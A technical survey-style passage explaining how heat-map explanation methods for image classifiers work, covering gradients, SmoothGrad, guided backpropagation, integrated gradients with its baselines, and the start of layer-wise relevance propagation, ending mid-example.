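# Heat-map explanations of image models: what each method costs and what it means by "important"

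## What does a heat-map explanation of an image model show?

A heat-map explanation is a coloured layer over a photograph that shows how important each part of the photograph was to one output of a computer-vision model. People use these maps to check, for example, whether a model recognised a dog from the dog itself or from the sofa it was lying on. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes heat maps as the most common way to present explanations that point to regions of an image. They are also called saliency maps, sensitivity maps and attribution maps, among other names. Dozens of methods produce them, requiring anywhere from one extra pass through the model to thousands, and the colours do not represent the same quantity in every method.

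### The model behind the map

To an image classifier, a photograph of a dog sitting beside a cat is an array of numbers. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the array contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function that turns this array into a list of scores, one for each class it can recognise. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes, including "boxer" (a breed of dog) and "tiger cat". The raw score of a class is its logit. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

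A forward pass runs the model once from pixels to class scores. A backward pass starts at one class score, such as the score for "boxer", and works back through the intermediate results stored during the forward pass. It computes how fast the score would change with each value inside the model and finally with each pixel. This list of rates is the gradient. A rate of 0.2 at a pixel on the dog's ear means that a small increase in that pixel's value would raise the boxer score by about a fifth of the increase. A single backward pass computes all 150,528 rates, so finding the gradient takes little compute.

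Many of the methods date from the years when convolutional networks dominated computer vision. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of values, called a feature map, that records where the filter's pattern occurs. Deeper layers have coarser grids. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, ends in 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. A feature map that responds to muzzles would have high values in the cells over the dog's face.

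A vision transformer instead cuts the photograph into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each of the 196 patches by a vector called a token. In every layer, an attention step updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, so the token for a patch of ear can take in information from a patch of muzzle. Many designs add a classification token that belongs to no patch, and the model computes the class scores from it.

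### One image, one output

*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, writes a heat map as a list $R^c = [R^c_1, \ldots, R^c_p]$ that gives each of the $p$ inputs a relevance value for one output $c$. Such a map is local, meaning that it explains the model's output for one photograph of a dog, say, rather than how the model treats dogs in general. In *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) contrast local maps with global methods, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Most maps are also post-hoc, meaning that the user computes them from a finished model without retraining it. Gomez and Mouchère separately discuss models with a built-in attention layer, which produce a map while making their decision.

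The superscript $c$ means that the map should depend on the chosen class. In the example photograph, a map for "boxer" should differ from a map for "tiger cat", but some methods produce nearly the same map for both. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a method that weights deep feature maps by gradients, showed this with a picture of both animals. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, highlighted both animals whichever class the user chose, and the two maps were indistinguishable. In another 2016 paper on the same method, also titled *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju and colleagues took images that contained exactly two labelled categories, drew a map for each category, and asked viewers which category a map depicted. Viewers answered correctly 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a coarse class-specific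 one.

Naming a class may not fully specify the question a heat map answers. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) see no consensus on what these maps are for, and they distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture could distinguish two breeds but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A user who takes a map made for one question as the answer to another will misread it.

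Even with the question fixed, a heat map shows which regions affected the score but not which features of those regions mattered. Bright colour on the dog's face doesn't show whether the shape of the muzzle or the colour of the coat moved the score. *CE-FAM* (2025) starts from this limitation, noting that users must work out the meaning of the highlighted regions for themselves.

### Logit or probability

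The "score" of a class can be its logit or its probability, and the two can give very different maps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the difference for gradients. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the softmax gives class $c$ the probability

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},$$

and for any pixel $x$ the gradients obey

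$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right).$$

Suppose the model gives "boxer" a probability of 0.6, "tiger cat" 0.3 and all other classes 0.1 between them. The gradient of the boxer probability is then 0.24 times the gradient of the boxer logit, minus 0.18 times that of the tiger-cat logit, minus small amounts for the rest. So a pixel gets a high value in the probability map if it raises the boxer logit relative to the logits of the other classes. A pixel that raises every logit equally gets zero, however large its value in the logit map.

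Lerma and Lucas point out that adding the same quantity to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, even when the quantity varies with the image. Two models can therefore give identical probabilities around a photograph and still have quite different logit maps. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, because the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1. At a probability of 0.999, the boxer logit's gradient enters the probability's gradient with a weight of about 0.001.

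*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls the choice between explaining a class's logit and explaining its probability "debated", and warns that logit maps can highlight regions belonging to other classes. It also proves that, before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map of a probability is a combination of the logit maps of all the classes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, take the logit as their convention. A heat map is hard to compare with any other if it is published without stating which score it explains.

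### From numbers to a picture

How the computed numbers become colours on the screen depends on further choices, including the unit each number describes. Some methods assign a value to every pixel, others to a region, such as a patch, a cell of a deep feature map or a superpixel (a group of neighbouring pixels that look alike). A Grad-CAM map from a 7 by 7 layer holds 49 numbers, which the software stretches over 50,176 pixels. This stretching produces the soft glow around the dog's head in such pictures.

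A method that works at the level of pixels yields three numbers for each pixel, one per colour channel, and the software must reduce them to one. For example, a pixel might have values of +3 for red, −2 for green and −1 for blue. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods, sums the channels and then by default takes the absolute value, which gives 0 and a blank spot. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) follows SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, in taking absolute values before summing. The same pixel then gets a 6 and may be among the brightest in the picture. Julia-XAI's *Getting started* offers the sum, the Euclidean length (here about 3.7) and the largest absolute value (here 3), and its example pictures differ visibly although the underlying numbers are the same.

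Absolute values also remove the sign, so a cat that may appear as evidence against "boxer" in a signed map may look as bright as the dog. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows its maps both ways, with separate colours for positive and negative importance in the signed version. Signed maps can mislead when the neutral colour doesn't fall on zero, as *Visualizing Results*, a guide to another attribution library, Zennit, explains. Zennit's default scale runs from blue through white to red. If the values run from −1 to 3 and the software sets the ends of the scale to those values, white falls on 1, and areas that mildly support the class look neutral. Extending the scale to run from −3 to 3 puts zero back on white.

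A few extreme pixels can leave the rest of a heat map nearly invisible, so most software clips their values. The SmoothGrad recipe caps values at the 99th percentile, which affects about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 map. Captum by default clips the strongest pixels that together hold 2% of the total attribution, which may be only a handful in a map with a few extreme values. If the software then scales each map to its own maximum, a map of tiny values looks as intense as a map of large ones. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends one common scale for all the images under comparison, set by the 99th percentile of the whole set. This works only within one method, since the values of different methods may be in different units.

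How a map is displayed also changes what viewers conclude from it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether each Grad-CAM map lined up with the object in its image. The answers depended on whether the map appeared as a heat map, as contour lines or as a plain mask. Viewers were more forgiving of maps that spilled over the object's edges than of maps that covered too little of it.

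### Where people look, and what the model used

Vision scientists used the term "saliency map" for a map of the places in a scene that draw the human eye, which they can check against eye-tracking records. In this report, a heat map always concerns a model. What draws the human eye can differ from what a model uses. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that, for two image classifiers, maps of human attention matched what the models used less well than Grad-CAM maps did. For models that detect and locate objects, human attention was a much better guide.

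That comparison relies on a distinction that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) set out for language models and that also applies to image models. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. If every boxer dog in the training photographs wore a red collar and the model learned to rely on the collar, people would find a map that covers the dog more plausible than one that highlights the collar, but only the collar map would be faithful. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also warns that scoring maps by how many of their important pixels fall inside a person's outline of the object measures only plausibility.

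A case in *Saliency Maps* shows how hard it is to judge a heat map by eye. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, labelled a photograph of a dog behind a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may have responded to the book, but there is no known correct explanation to check the maps against. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, such as deletion and insertion scores, which track the class score as pixels are removed or restored in the map's order of importance.

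### The families of methods

Textbooks and surveys group the methods differently. *Saliency Maps* has two groups, Gomez and Mouchère have three plus the attention models, and the table below uses six, one for each question the methods start from. White-box methods need the model's internal values or gradients, while black-box methods need only its outputs. Methods that hide parts of an image use a mask, a pattern that sets which parts stay and which are replaced by a baseline. The baseline represents "nothing there" and can be, for instance, black, a blurred copy of the image or the dataset's average colour. Many decomposition methods also need a baseline, because they divide up the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. A map has completeness when its values add up exactly to that difference, as integrated gradients is designed to ensure.

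| Family | Question, for the class "boxer" | Examples | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | How fast would the score change if this pixel changed slightly? | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | White-box |
| Decomposition | How much of the score does this pixel account for? | Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation | White-box |
| Deep-layer maps | Which areas of a late layer support the class? | CAM, Grad-CAM | White-box |
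| Hiding parts | What happens to the score when this part disappears? | Occlusion, LIME, RISE | Black-box |
| Attention | From which patches did the transformer gather information? | Last-layer attention, attention rollout | White-box |
| Trained explainers | What importance does a second network predict for this part? | Networks that predict Shapley values | Varies |

These categories overlap. A part's Shapley value is the average effect on the score of adding that part to every possible combination of the other parts, so methods that estimate it, such as SHAP, hide parts in order to divide up the score. For a trained explainer, also called an amortized explainer, a developer trains a second network once for a given model, and that network then outputs each heat map in one forward pass. The meaning of its numbers depends on what the developer trained it to predict.

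The questions in the table can have different answers for the same model and photograph. For example, a pixel on the dog's ear can have a gradient of zero even though hiding the whole ear would halve the boxer score. Sarpong and Commey claim more generally that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. Each method defines "important" by fixing what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the image with, or which altered images count as its neighbours.

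## Which pixels would change the score if they changed slightly?

The plain gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass (*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), and most other white-box methods build on it.

 

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the simplest possible classifier, in which the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. The size of a pixel's weight then gives its importance in every image. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to one photograph $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score:

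$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient, here of the logit of one class, such as "boxer". They include three derivatives for each pixel, one per colour channel $k$, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|.$$

This drops the derivative's sign, which may carry little information about the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, which may have negative derivatives when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. They got clearer pictures on ImageNet by taking absolute values. Their handwritten digits are always white, so positive derivatives do indicate support for the class.

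Bright pixels in the map mark places where a small change to the image would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They used the map to start a colour-based segmentation of the object, then drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from labelled object locations. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it will cover the evidence.

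### Evidence with a gradient of zero

Suppose the boxer logit depends on the dog's muzzle through the term $10\min(m, 1)$, where $m$ measures how strongly the network's muzzle filters respond. At $m = 1.5$, the term is at its maximum of 10. A slight change to a muzzle pixel might move $m$ to 1.49 or 1.51, but the term stays at 10, so the muzzle pixels get a gradient of zero from it. Yet hiding the muzzle would reduce $m$ to 0 and lower the logit by 10.

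When the score is saturated, the map still correctly shows how slight changes to the pixels would affect it. The map misleads only users who take it to show what the score depends on. Integrated gradients deals with saturation by adding up derivatives along a path from a baseline to the photograph.

### Why the maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps usually look like scattered dots, somewhat denser around the object. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the dots may be accurate, since the network might depend on isolated pixels all over the image. But they think it more likely that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look the same.

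To show this, they changed a photograph in small steps into a copy with very faint noise, which a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. Such jumps are unsurprising in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. When a slight change to the image switches a unit on or off, the derivatives that run through that unit change abruptly.

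*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the noise to the way networks shrink their feature maps. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, the cell that held this value receives the whole derivative and the other cells get zero, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling spreads the derivative over the window. In ResNet-50, the fine-grained part of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. The jumps also appeared in an untrained network, so at least some of the dots come from the architecture rather than from what the network learned about dogs.

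### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method Smilkov and colleagues propose, replaces the gradient at one image with an average over its neighbourhood:

1. Make $n$ copies of the photograph and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the pixels of each.
2. Compute the gradient map for the same class on every copy.
3. Average the $n$ maps.

If $M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$ and $\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_n$ are the noise patterns, the result is

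$$\frac{M_c(x + \epsilon_1) + \cdots + M_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}.$$

Smilkov and colleagues state the noise level as a share of the range between the image's lowest and highest values. For Inception v3, a convolutional network, 10% to 20% best balanced a clean map with a recognisable object. That is a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is plainly visible. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose both values by eye, and the best noise level varied from image to image.

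The average has an exact meaning. Sarpong and Commey show that, under mild conditions, the average of the signed gradients is the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score for an image is the mean score over all its noisy copies:

$$\nabla \tilde{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\right], \qquad \tilde{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[f(x+\epsilon)\right].$$

So a SmoothGrad value is the rate at which this mean score would change with the pixel. SmoothGrad can also reduce the effect of saturation. If the noise pushes $m$ below 1 in a fifth of the copies, the muzzle term has an average slope of 2 with respect to $m$ instead of zero. If the noise is too weak to push $m$ below 1 in any copy, the slope stays at zero. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly calls the result slightly less local than the plain gradient.

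The identity holds only if the derivatives keep their signs when they are averaged. Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, which is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Take a pixel whose derivative is +3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half. The signed average is 0, because the mean score doesn't respond to the pixel. The average of the absolute values is 3, because the score of each copy does respond. VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives across the same noisy copies, which is 9 here but would be 0 for a pixel with a steady derivative of +3. It therefore marks where sensitivity is unstable, so a bright VarGrad map is not a stronger version of a SmoothGrad map.

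The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. Half of the noisy copies of a black pixel, for example, have a negative brightness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add noise to nearly every SmoothGrad map, as much as 12.62% by its measure, and proposes adaptive sampling as a remedy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* also warns that the noisy images should stay within the valid range. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both.

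### Filtering the gradient

FORGrad, a method by Muzellec and colleagues, filters noise out of the gradient. It uses a Fourier transform to split the gradient map into patterns of different fineness, from broad patches (low frequencies) to changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies), and discards everything above a cut-off frequency. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's derivative over noisy copies of the image, whereas FORGrad blends the derivatives of neighbouring pixels in a single image, so a filtered value no longer describes the sensitivity to its own pixel alone.

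Filtering would be a mistake if the fine detail carried real information about the model. Muzellec and colleagues tested this by using gradients to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. Filtered gradients predicted this almost as well as the originals, and much better than gradients of zero, shuffled gradients or random noise.

They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method by trying a range of values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the highest faithfulness, which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score. On ResNet-50, with a separate set of images, filtering raised the faithfulness of the plain gradient from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37, but lowered that of VarGrad from 0.36 to 0.35. RISE, a black-box method that hides random parts of the image, reached 0.41.

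These gains come partly from choosing the cut-off that maximised the same measure. A second measure, which correlates the map with the drop in score when random sets of pixels are removed, hardly changed (0.40 before filtering and 0.39 after, for the plain gradient). Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the measure's bias towards fine-grained maps. For most methods, the maps did become more stable under small changes to the image, even though the cut-off was not tuned for stability. The benefit was smaller for a vision transformer than for convolutional networks, so transformer gradients may have a different source of noise.

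### Changing the backward pass

Deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce cleaner pictures by changing the backward rule for ReLUs. Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvnet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show which pattern in an image had activated a given feature map. It runs the network's operations in reverse and sets negative values to zero at every layer. They reasoned that since a ReLU never outputs a negative value, a reconstruction of its output shouldn't contain any either. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from this zeroing, the procedure matches ordinary backpropagation.

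Let $x$ be the value that entered a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $x$ is positive. Deconvnet ignores $x$ and passes $R$ on if $R$ is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, requires both to be positive. Four units cover all the cases:

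| Unit | Forward input $x$ | Signal from above $R$ | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a pixel feeds unit A with a weight of 1, unit C with a weight of 2, and no other unit. Its true derivative is $5 \times 1 + (-3) \times 2 = -1$, so brightening the pixel slightly would lower the score, but deconvnet and guided backpropagation both give it +5. A pixel that feeds only unit B has a true derivative of zero because the unit is off, but deconvnet gives it a value of 4 times its weight.

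The results are no longer derivatives of the model's score or of any smoothed version of it. Springenberg and colleagues call them an "imputed version" of the gradient. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that guided backpropagation highlights a pixel only if some path from it to the output runs entirely through active units and positive derivatives. The map can therefore omit evidence that works by suppressing something else, such as a muzzle shape that turns off a cat detector.

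In return, guided backpropagation produces sharp maps. Springenberg and colleagues found that it gave recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, where deconvnet failed. In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, it produced the sharpest maps of all on some images but failed on others, especially those with a uniform background. Sharpness is weak evidence in its favour, since the method fails later tests of whether a map depends on the trained model at all.

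### Same probabilities, different gradients

Even an exact gradient may reveal less about a classifier's decision than it seems to. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) start from the fact, which Lerma and Lucas also note, that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a developer adds ten times the value of the top-left pixel to each of a classifier's 1,000 logits, the derivative at that pixel rises by 10 in every class's logit map. More generally, adding a function $g(x)$ to all the logits adds $\nabla g$ to each of their gradients, so a developer could choose $g$ to make the maps highlight almost anything.

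Nobody deliberately plants a $g$ in an ordinary classifier, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine $g$ there either. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why logit gradients look like objects at all. They hypothesise that each logit acts as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, a measure of how typical an image is of the class. The boxer gradient then shows which changes would make the photograph more typical of boxers, rather than which changes would better distinguish it from other classes.

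Srinivas and Fleuret tested the hypothesis with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. One extra training term brought the implied densities closer to the real images, and another moved them further away. They then replaced the least important pixels according to each gradient map and measured the remaining accuracy. Gradients from the model with better densities identified the ordinary model's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary model's own gradients did. This supports the hypothesis, but it also makes it harder to justify reading a gradient map as an account of one particular model's reasoning, since the better map came from a different model.

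Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only on models trained with such a term or with a penalty on large gradients. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy here, from 78.01% to 72.20% and 76.60% respectively. Taking the gradient of a probability, or of the difference between two logits, cancels $g$ without either kind of training.

In practice, the gradient is still not unique. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative with respect to a pixel can change by 10. Signed SmoothGrad would average out a ripple this fine, but it would not remove a smooth function $g$ added to the logits.

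## How can the whole score be divided among the pixels?

A gradient shows how changing an input would change the score, but not how much each input contributed to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so any extra money should go into the second. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes more to the final capital, 105,000 dollars compared with 10,000, despite its smaller gradient.

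Decomposition methods do the same accounting for a class score. They give each pixel a share, and most of them aim for completeness, which requires the shares to add up to the difference between two scores:

$$\sum_i A_i(x, x') = F(x) - F(x').$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ the baseline, $F$ the class score and $A_i$ the share of pixel value $i$. If the boxer logit is 12 for the photograph and 2 for a black baseline image, the shares add up to 10. A share of −0.5 means the pixel's value lowered the logit by 0.5 compared with the baseline value. When the baseline's score is close to zero, the shares add up to roughly the photograph's score.

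Completeness doesn't settle how to divide the total. Giving all 150,528 pixel values an equal share would satisfy it too, and would explain nothing.

### Gradient times input

For a linear model there is an obvious way to divide the score. As *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* sets out, the score is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, so input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input carries this over to a deep network by using the derivative in place of the weight:

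$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input takes no more computation than a plain gradient. According to Ancona and colleagues, it was first proposed to make maps sharper, though it remains unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph that the gradient is multiplied by.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) describes the method as a first-order approximation with a fixed reference of zero. The method assumes that the score changed at its present rate all the way from zero to the photograph, which is true for a linear model. For $F(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the derivative is 6, so the method gives a contribution of $6 \times 3 = 18$, although the score rose from 0 to 9. When a score has saturated, like the muzzle term that had stopped rising at 10, the derivative is zero, so the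 share is also zero.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, replaces the gradient at the photograph with its average along a straight line from the baseline. With a black baseline, the line is a series of images that brighten gradually from black to the full photograph. The share of pixel value $i$ is

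$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The integral is the average rate at which the score responded to the pixel along the way, and the factor in front is the distance the pixel travelled.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-input network that shows what this repairs:

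$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ its derivative is 0, so both the plain gradient and gradient times input are 0, even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Along the line from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the input's change of 2, which gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole change in the output.

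Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced images:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the toy network, five steps evaluate the derivative at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of the five derivatives are 1, so the sum is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, the sum is 0.96. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check that most heat-map methods lack. If the shares don't add up to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$, the user should increase $m$.

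"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" tests the method on an ImageNet classifier and on a network that grades diabetic eye disease, with a black baseline for both. In its example retinal photograph, the high values fall on a few spots that look like lesions. Pixels at the edges of the lesions have positive shares of the score and pixels inside have negative ones, which the paper interprets as a sign that the network relies mainly on the boundary.

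### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method by its mathematical properties because they distrusted experiments. When a test goes badly, they argue, the cause may be the altered images, the model or the heat-map method, and no test they could think of separated the three. They set out two requirements that any method should meet:

- **Sensitivity.** If the photograph and the baseline differ in one input only, and their scores differ, that input must get a non-zero share. The plain gradient fails this on the toy network.
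- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same map, however their layers are arranged.

Integrated gradients satisfies invariance because it depends only on derivatives of the function the network computes. It satisfies completeness because the derivatives along a path add up to the change in score between its ends. For this method, completeness also guarantees sensitivity. An input that stays at its baseline value along the path gets zero, so if only one input changes, it must get the whole difference in score. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that completeness doesn't guarantee sensitivity for attribution methods in general.

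A map that meets these requirements can still be unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which a tiny change in the image can change the integrated-gradients map abruptly. One example is a function that returns the larger of two values, as a max-pooling layer does. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0.99), the first value is larger along the entire line between them, so it gets a share of 1 and the second gets 0. With an input of (0.99, 1), the shares swap. If the two values are equal, the derivative doesn't exist anywhere on the line, so integrated gradients can't assign shares.

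### A black baseline hides black pixels

If the baseline is black, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so those pixels get no share of the score even if the network relied on them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies a blackbird, where the bird's own black pixels would get no credit. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, describe a more serious case. Black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, and a software vendor who leaves the baseline at its default of zero would deliver maps in which the fracture looks unimportant. A radiologist they interviewed worried that a badly set parameter like this could have life-or-death consequences.

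The map correctly divides up the difference in score between this X-ray and a black one, and the two don't differ at those pixels. Changing the baseline can change a pixel's share. Suppose a pixel with a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, enters the score through the term $4x$. Its share is +2 against black, −2 against white and 0 against mid-grey. Koenen and Wright observed the same effect in a simulation with tabular data, where a variable with a large share against a baseline of zero could lose most of it when the baseline was the variable's average. Users also need to know what zero stands for in their software. If the software subtracts the average colour before passing the image to the network, an all-zero baseline is that average colour rather than black.

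Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance could also score zero for "elephant", and the map would then include artefacts of the disturbance. A black image and an image of random noise both meet their conditions, but they prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly.

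### Other baselines, paths and units

Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline and the path as two separate choices, and most variants of integrated gradients change one of them.

A simple remedy for the black-pixel problem is to average the maps from a black and a white baseline. This can give a black pixel a non-zero share, but it may only move the blind spot. In the linear example above, the mid-grey pixel's shares of +2 and −2 average to zero. Expected gradients averages over many baselines drawn from the training images. Lundstrom and colleagues report that its inventors objected to plain black and white images because they are unlike anything the network saw in training. The method's shares add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the baselines, so they show what sets this photograph apart from a typical one. This total also links the method to Shapley values.

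Guided IG keeps the baseline but replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the model. Its inventors attributed noisy maps to noise that builds up along the path, and they designed the adaptive path to avoid it. The shares still add up to the same total, because the difference in score between the two images doesn't depend on the path. But the method divides that total differently, and each pixel's share now depends on a path that the algorithm chose for this particular model.

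Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur. Its inventors worried that a separate baseline image might add information of its own. A black pixel next to bright ones starts out grey in the blurred copy, so its value changes as the blur is removed and it can receive a share of the score. The heat map then shows which details raised the score as they came into focus.

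Boggust and colleagues class XRAI with integrated gradients as a path-based method, but XRAI divides the photograph into segments and ranks them by the shares of the score assigned to their pixels. A segment that covers the dog's ear can rank highly even when its pixels have scattered positive and negative values. However, the map can't show detail finer than the segments.

### Passing the score back through the layers

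*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score one layer at a time. LRP starts with the class score, usually the logit, and treats it as the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, until the relevance reaches the pixels. *What is relevant in a text document?* gives the guiding principle as conservation, which means that the relevances in each layer add up to the score.

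A rule decides how each unit divides its relevance. Let $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, before the nonlinearity, and let $s_j$ be the sum of all contributions to unit $j$ plus its bias. Under the epsilon rule, input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{s_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}\, R_j.$$

Each input gets relevance in proportion to its contribution. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero.

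Take a layer with three inputs, with values 2, 1 and 1, and two units, A and B, without biases. The weights into A are 2, −2 and 1, and the weights into B are 1, 2 and −3. Multiplying each input by its weight gives contributions of 4, −2 and 1 to A, which add up to 3, and 2, 2 and −3 to B, which add up to 1. Suppose A has received a relevance of 12 from the layers above, and B a relevance of 6.

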